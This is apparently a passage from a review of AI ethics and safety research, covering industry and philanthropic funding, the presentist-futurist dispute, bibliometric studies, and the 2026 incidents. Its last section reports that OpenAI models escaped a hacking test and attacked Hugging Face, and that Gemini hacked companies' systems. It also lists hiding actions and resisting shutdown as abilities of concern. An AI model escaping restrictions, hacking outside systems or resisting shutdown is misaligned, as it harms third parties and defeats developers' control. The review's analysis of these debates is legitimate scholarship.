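Abdalla and Abdalla were mostly concerned that funding affects which questions professors study. They thought that a professor who needs a company's money will propose work the company is likely to approve, even if nobody intends to manipulate anyone. They did not test this by comparing the papers of professors with and without grants, and they said they could not prove that companies meant to influence universities. The best objection is that an old grant for faster image recognition may have no effect on a later paper about discrimination. Mohamed Abdalla had interned at Google, which would count as a tie under the study's rules, and he still criticised the industry.

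### An audit that the company paid for

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) examines the leading conference on fairness in computing, which grew out of a workshop that the Harvard and MIT fund had supported. Its main evidence is one case, a 2021 paper that audited hiring software from the company Pymetrics.

The software gave job applicants tasks similar to those in an IQ test and scored how closely the applicants resembled an employer's successful staff. The auditors found that it met an American guideline known as the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, if the software passes 50% of the men who apply, for example, it should pass at least 40% of the women.

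Pymetrics funded the university team and set the scope of the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors, including the company's chief executive, worked for Pymetrics. The paper disclosed all this. Pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently audited".

Young and colleagues objected that the company had chosen the audit's question, and doubted that the authors would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. The audit could not establish whether people who do well in the tasks are good at the job, or whether resembling the current staff is a fair reason to hire someone. Nothing in the case suggests that the auditors got the wrong answer to the question they were given.

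The need for the company's cooperation justifies doing the audit, but not calling it independent. Only the company could provide the source code, so there might have been no audit without its help, and a narrow test is more useful than a company's unsupported promise.

The conference also had close ties to the industry. Its sponsors in 2021 included Google DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as charities such as the MacArthur and Ford foundations. For the following year's meeting, Microsoft (2022) listed 17 accepted papers and nine members of the steering committee. In an anonymous survey of participants, published as *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), one person wrote that some questions "are difficult to ask within industrial research". Sixty people took part, too few to show how often companies prevented anyone from asking such questions.

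### Dependence without a grant

Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's co-founder, argued in *The steep cost of capture* (2021) that grants were only part of the problem, because the methods that came to dominate AI after 2012 depend on data and computing power that a few companies control. A professor who refuses a company's grants may still need its computers, and may avoid a subject for fear of losing access to them. *Capital and CHI* (2025) makes a related argument about research on how people use computers. Both works are theoretical, so they explain how influence might work but don't measure its size.

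A large study of citations fits Whittaker's account. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% acknowledged company funding. Of these, 12% were highly cited, compared with 2% of the papers that acknowledged no funding. This difference could be because companies fund people who were already successful.

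The argument is strongest for research on the largest models and weaker for much of AI ethics. ProPublica tested the COMPAS scores with public records, and AI Now's researchers studied predictive policing by reading official investigations, so neither needed a company's computers. It is harder for scholars to study how a chatbot affects its users, because the company has the conversations.

### What companies study

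*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares the subjects of 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, sorted with the help of a language model. Company researchers increasingly worked on aligning and testing models before release, while universities came to do most of the research on bias. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice.

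Companies seem to be avoiding questions that could hurt their products, but if that were the whole explanation, the figure for universities should be higher than 6%. The shortage of data probably matters too, since universities can't easily study conversations they aren't allowed to see. The Omidyar Network, which has also funded AI Now, helped pay for this study, so readers might reasonably ask about the interests of the study's donors too.

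*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed comparison. It checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found such ties for 49% of the papers, although a reader could have identified them in only 20%.

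Papers with company ties were more common in research on why users share false information than in research on how the platforms themselves work. Research on sharing directs attention to users' choices rather than the companies' designs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not prove that money caused the difference. Companies may support people who already prefer certain subjects, or researchers may need a company's help to run certain experiments. In either case, a company's choice of whom to help affects which subjects are studied most.

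Disclosure would at least let readers judge for themselves, but it is unreliable in AI policy too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote an article on how to regulate AI had undisclosed ties to companies that such rules might affect.

### Effective altruist money and the culture of AI safety

Charitable donors can also influence research. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that by 2023 Open Philanthropy had given about $330 million to reduce extreme risks from AI. They write that this funding let Open Philanthropy "express its strategic preferences" across the field through training courses, conferences, research grants and new organisations.

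Ahmed and colleagues studied how this field became a community with its own ways of deciding what to believe, looking at online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a university group, take a job at an AI company and follow new research on the same forums. At each stage, the student meets people with similar assumptions about which risks matter most.

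Such a community can work quickly because its members trust one another, but it may overlook objections that an outsider would raise. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws this concern from Ahmed's work and proposes that researchers share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers who worked outside academia avoided its bad habits but may have lost some of its strengths.

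Ahmed and colleagues give a good account of how money and social ties can direct people toward certain questions. Their method is less suited to showing that donors changed anyone's conclusions. They deliberately studied one community, so they had no comparison group. Many of its members feared advanced AI before anyone offered them a grant, so the money may have brought together people who already agreed.

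In 2023 Open Philanthropy also offered prizes for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The contest received 135 entries, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. This suggests that Open Philanthropy wanted more than agreement, but it still chose the questions, and even a good essay on biased hiring software would not have answered them.

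The strongest defence of these grants is that nobody else would have paid. When Open Philanthropy funded Russell's centre in 2016, it knew of no other donor that would consider giving a substantial amount soon. The National Science Foundation grant that Russell had applied for would have brought only about $700,000 to $1 million a year. Without a dominant donor, the centre might have been much smaller or might never have opened.

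Campos and Schiff explain this defence with an imaginary researcher, Alice. The effect of a grant to Alice is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. If ten other teams are already working on her problem, the difference may be small. By the same reasoning, a grant matters most when few others are working on or funding a subject, as was the case with early AI safety.

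This is a good reason to have accepted the money in 2016, but the donor's influence could still do harm. A sole donor has more power over which questions are studied than one of many, because researchers it turns down have no other funder to ask. Public funding could reduce that dependence. The National Science Foundation started a programme on safe learning systems in 2023, but Open Philanthropy helped to pay for that too.

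## How the missions differed

The institutes differed partly because of money, but also because their founders disagreed about which harms mattered most, which AI systems would cause them, how to prevent them and who needed to listen. The table compares seven of the nine bodies on these points. The other two, the Future of Life Institute and the Harvard and MIT fund, mostly paid for other people's research.

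| Body | Harms | Systems | Means | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme centre | Autonomous weapons, and problems raised by "greater-than-human-level intelligence" | Mostly future ones | Philosophy, social science and computer science | Everyone: it would "lead the global conversation" |
| Berkeley centre (CHAI) | Capable machines that pursue the wrong objective | Future ones, more capable than people | Mathematics, to design "provably beneficial systems" | AI researchers |
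| AI Now | Unfair decisions, for instance about "who gets released from jail" | Those already in use | Social and legal research, to act on concerns "right now" | Civil rights groups, lawyers and public agencies |
| DeepMind Ethics and Society | Any harm among the "real-world impacts of AI" | All of them | Research, and help for engineers to "put ethics into practice" | Engineers and society |
| GovAI | War, lasting tyranny, loss of control and ruinous competition | "Advanced AI systems" | Policy research and advice | Governments and AI companies |
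| Partnership on AI | Careless or poorly explained uses of AI | Mostly those on sale | Company practice | Member companies and the public |
| AI100 | 18 subjects, from privacy to loss of control | Present and future ones | Expert reports, through "an enduring process" | Researchers, officials and the public |

The Leverhulme quotations come from Ó hÉigeartaigh's announcement, the AI Now quotations from its founders' remarks as reported by NYU Tandon, and the DeepMind quotations from Legassick and Harding. GovAI's closest equivalent to a founding statement was Dafoe's 2018 agenda.

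The Berkeley centre and AI Now had the least in common. The Berkeley centre studied how to build machines that accept correction, using theoretical work such as theorems about assistance games. AI Now studied harms such as wrong risk scores for defendants, using tools such as impact assessments. Neither institute's methods would solve the other's problems. DeepMind's mission statement was broad enough to cover almost any research.

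### Work that outgrew the founding statements

The Leverhulme centre's announcement quoted Stephen Hawking, who thought human-level AI would probably be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity". The centre's later work on hiring software and gender had little to do with human-level AI.

At AI Now's launch, Crawford spoke of AI's "extraordinary potential upsides", including lower energy use and help decoding ancient languages. She also saw an opportunity to influence how people designed and used AI tools. By 2026 the institute was campaigning against data centres, partly because of their electricity use.

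Legassick and Harding started from the premise that all AI applications "should remain under meaningful human control" and serve socially beneficial purposes. If the former employee's account is correct, Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon doesn't guarantee meaningful human control or socially beneficial use.

GovAI and the Partnership stayed closer to their aims, which was easier for the Partnership because it had promised little beyond guidance and discussion.

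### Presentists and futurists

The dispute over near-term and long-term concerns predates most of the institutes. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) cites Seth Baum, who called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists". It also quotes a 2016 article in which Crawford called worries about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Some futurists replied that extinction would be far worse than any present problem.

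The two camps often misunderstood each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Dafoe and Russell answered that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

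The argument reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

### The distraction argument

Some critics of such warnings argue that work on a speculative disaster diverts limited money, talent and public attention from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the result "deferred justice", because those people have to wait until someone has dealt with a danger that may never arrive. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says the public is being asked to ignore data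 centres and the use of AI in war.

The other complaint is that the warnings help AI companies. A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. If few outsiders understand the danger, a government may ask the company's experts to write the rules. According to the AI Now Institute, its own Amba Kak argued in September that doomsday warnings let companies present themselves as the only ones able to solve problems they had created. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, consider the same warnings from the public's side, arguing that people who fund and fuel this technology should demand more from its makers than promises of economic growth.

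In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the first complaint on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments could not show how a donor with a fixed budget or a legislature with limited time would react, and in those cases the two concerns compete more directly.

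The second complaint is harder to test. A warning can be true even if companies benefit from it, so their motives do not show whether the danger is real. Kak herself said that the alarm over AI had opened a "policy window", which suggests the alarm may help the industry's critics too.

Engineers object that demands for justice in AI ethics don't specify what a programmer should change in a model's training, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. This is fair criticism of some of the literature, but AI Now's procedure for public agencies was quite specific. Its instructions were for officials because they decide whether to buy the software.

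### The danger of waiting

The opposite argument is that preparation takes time. Suppose a safeguard needs four years of research and dangerous systems are three years away. Researchers who start today finish one year late. If they wait for the first serious accident, they finish four years late. The faster AI improves, the less time there is between the first clear evidence of a danger and the danger itself.

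Safety researchers want to act on weaker evidence than they would need for a smaller risk, because nobody could correct a mistake that left people permanently unable to control their machines. Present harms can also be terrible, but a court can release a prisoner and a government can pay a benefit that a program wrongly refused.

Paul Christiano, among the most respected of these researchers, won a Future of Life Institute grant in 2015. He long expected AI to improve fairly gradually and thought people would probably make it safe. But in September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit to work on the problem. His warning carries more weight because of his earlier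 optimism, though it is still a judgement.

Other researchers worry more about companies' priorities than about a date. Those interviewed in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) said the leading companies were so focused on building more capable and independent systems that safety was falling behind.

People can use this reasoning to justify almost any precaution by imagining a bad enough disaster. So it needs some evidence that the disaster is likely enough to worry about, and AI Now's Heidy Khlaaf thinks that evidence is missing.

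### Khlaaf's demand for evidence

Khlaaf is a former safety engineer at OpenAI. According to the AI Now Institute, she distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction in WIRED on 10 November 2026, and pointed to the established field of risk assessment. She had told CNN in September that scientific claims have to be falsifiable: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." She worries much more about unreliable AI being used where a wrong answer can kill someone.

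In conventional risk assessment, engineers define what a system will be used for, list the ways it could cause harm, and estimate how likely and severe each harm is. Then they have to show that their safeguards work. A hospital could do this for a program that recommends drug doses. It would be much harder for AI in general, which has no single use and no agreed list of failures.

The method can cover disasters that have never happened. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown at a reactor that has never had one by working out which pumps, valves and power supplies would have to fail and combining their known failure rates. Nobody has comparable rates for an AI agent's attempts to get around its restrictions. Khlaaf therefore has a good case against the popular estimates of 10% or 20%, which a critic quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) called a "gut feeling".

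Her argument is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the danger, because researchers can test parts of the claim. Axios lists several abilities that an AI would need to improve greatly before it could cause such a catastrophe, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. No progress on any of these in new models would count against Christiano's fear, while progress on all of them would give Khlaaf less reason to call it fear-mongering.

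### Four questions in place of two camps

Several people at the institutes objected to the division between short-term and long-term concerns. In 2019 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers and technologists" and called the split a mistake because their subjects were connected. For example, methods that explain why a program refused someone a loan might later help engineers check what a more capable system is doing. AI100 leaders Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues took a similar view in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), arguing that both short-term and long-term effects were critically important.

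Prunkl worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Whittlestone at the Leverhulme centre. They thought that "near-term" and "long-term" each combined answers to four different questions, about capability, timing, certainty and scale, and that every answer was a matter of degree. They placed several institutes on a chart of capability and timing. The table extends the comparison of AI Now and GovAI to certainty and scale, using the institutes' early work.

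| Question | AI Now | GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: present systems or much more advanced ones? | Present | Both |
| Timing: immediate effects or distant ones? | Immediate | Mostly distant |
| Certainty: well-understood problems or speculative ones? | Well documented, like the faulty police records | Often speculative |
| Scale: harms of any size or only very large ones? | Any size, including one person's lost hours of home care | Very large |

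The two institutes are now closer together on this chart than their reputations suggest. AI Now's current argument about corporate power concerns present systems whose effects could last for decades. GovAI also works in that part of the chart, which Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected. One of their examples was whether unfair decisions by existing programs could make inequality permanent. Someone who thinks only about near-term bias and long-term superintelligence could easily miss that question.

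The scheme makes disagreements clearer but does not resolve them. Two donors may agree on all the facts and still fund different work if one believes in helping the worst-off first and the other gives future generations equal weight. The best-understood problems are seldom the most extreme, so a donor usually has to accept less certainty to work on the largest risks.

### What the field studies

Two recent studies measured parts of the division. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what AI safety research is about. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work on 1 November 2023 and added papers connected to 11 influential ones. They chose 383 of the 2,783 candidates and sorted those into eight kinds of risk.

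Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the largest group of papers they reviewed dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a program misclassify its input. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, a category that included work on machines that accept correction. They concluded that AI safety is much broader than existential risk, and that treating the two as the same drives away people who could help.

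Their method made that result more likely. One of their search terms was "robust", which is a common word in papers about noisy data. They also left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers who worry about extinction publish much of their work. The review shows that people can contribute to AI safety without thinking about extinction, but it doesn't measure what share of today's safety researchers do so.

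In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation reports on its survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries about what worried them most about AI. It found little sign that existential risk was their main concern. But people can take a risk seriously without worrying about it most, and the survey came before the incidents of summer 2026.

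### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration by searching 102,329 papers, from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, for 114 terms typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics. They then used a language model to remove papers that were not about either subject. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 contained only ethics terms, and 609 contained both.

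Next they mapped who had written papers together among the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety author and 68.2% for those involving an ethics author. These percentages imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety authors, 36 were between two ethics authors and 17 were between the fields. If the same authors had chosen partners without regard to field, about 49 would have been between the fields.

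The study's percentages probably overstate the separation between the fields. More than half of the 4,564 authors (2,328) had used both sets of terms, but the percentages leave no room for a mixed group. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have excluded these people or assigned each of them to one side, which hides some of the people who connect the fields. The study also doesn't compare the two fields with other neighbouring subjects. Specialists usually write with others in their speciality, so researchers on computer vision and on language might look just as separate.

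Roytburg and Miller also warned that the links between safety and ethics depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from AI research in general, where a few senior people write papers with many others.

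Another result is better evidence that the safety and ethics fields are further apart than chance would make them, though the difference is modest. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled.

The study left out journals, preprints and most reports, so it missed much of what AI Now and GovAI publish. Co-authorship also doesn't show whether people read each other's work. A safety researcher might learn a lot from a paper on discrimination without writing a paper with its author.

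### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, both camps had a real case to debate. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models hacked the systems around the test, escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate damage was limited, but that observers called the incident the first real-world case of loss of control.

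*We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists further safety breaches by OpenAI's models and Google's announcement that Gemini had hacked three companies' systems in May. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea.

These incidents do not fit the old division. The systems already existed and the harm was immediate, as in AI ethics, but the behaviour resembled what Bostrom had feared. They made one part of the long-term argument less speculative, because software had now got around its developers' restrictions. The larger fear, that AI could cause humanity to lose control, remains unproven. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Axios cites, found that current systems could not do this, and an agent that escapes from one test is still very far from it.

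Some writers seem to agree in part about what governments should do. In Nature on 22 September, Khlaaf argued that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as airlines and banks do. The following month, Russell similarly asked governments to certify AI models as they certify aircraft. Futrelle told readers of The Nation, a left-wing magazine, to be afraid and to regulate aggressively (*Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, 2026).

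There is much less agreement about why. Khlaaf saw the Hugging Face attack as a familiar kind of negligence, saying that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI has many real risks but thinks the constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing factions where people used to see two sides.

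The agendas have therefore moved closer on remedies, but they still differ on the dangers that justify them. The evidence for this is mainly articles and interviews from a few months, and Roytburg and Miller's data end too early to show whether safety and ethics researchers now work together more. A law limiting how capable a model could become would test this agreement, because it would address Christiano's fear but do little for a patient harmed by an unreliable model that a hospital already uses.
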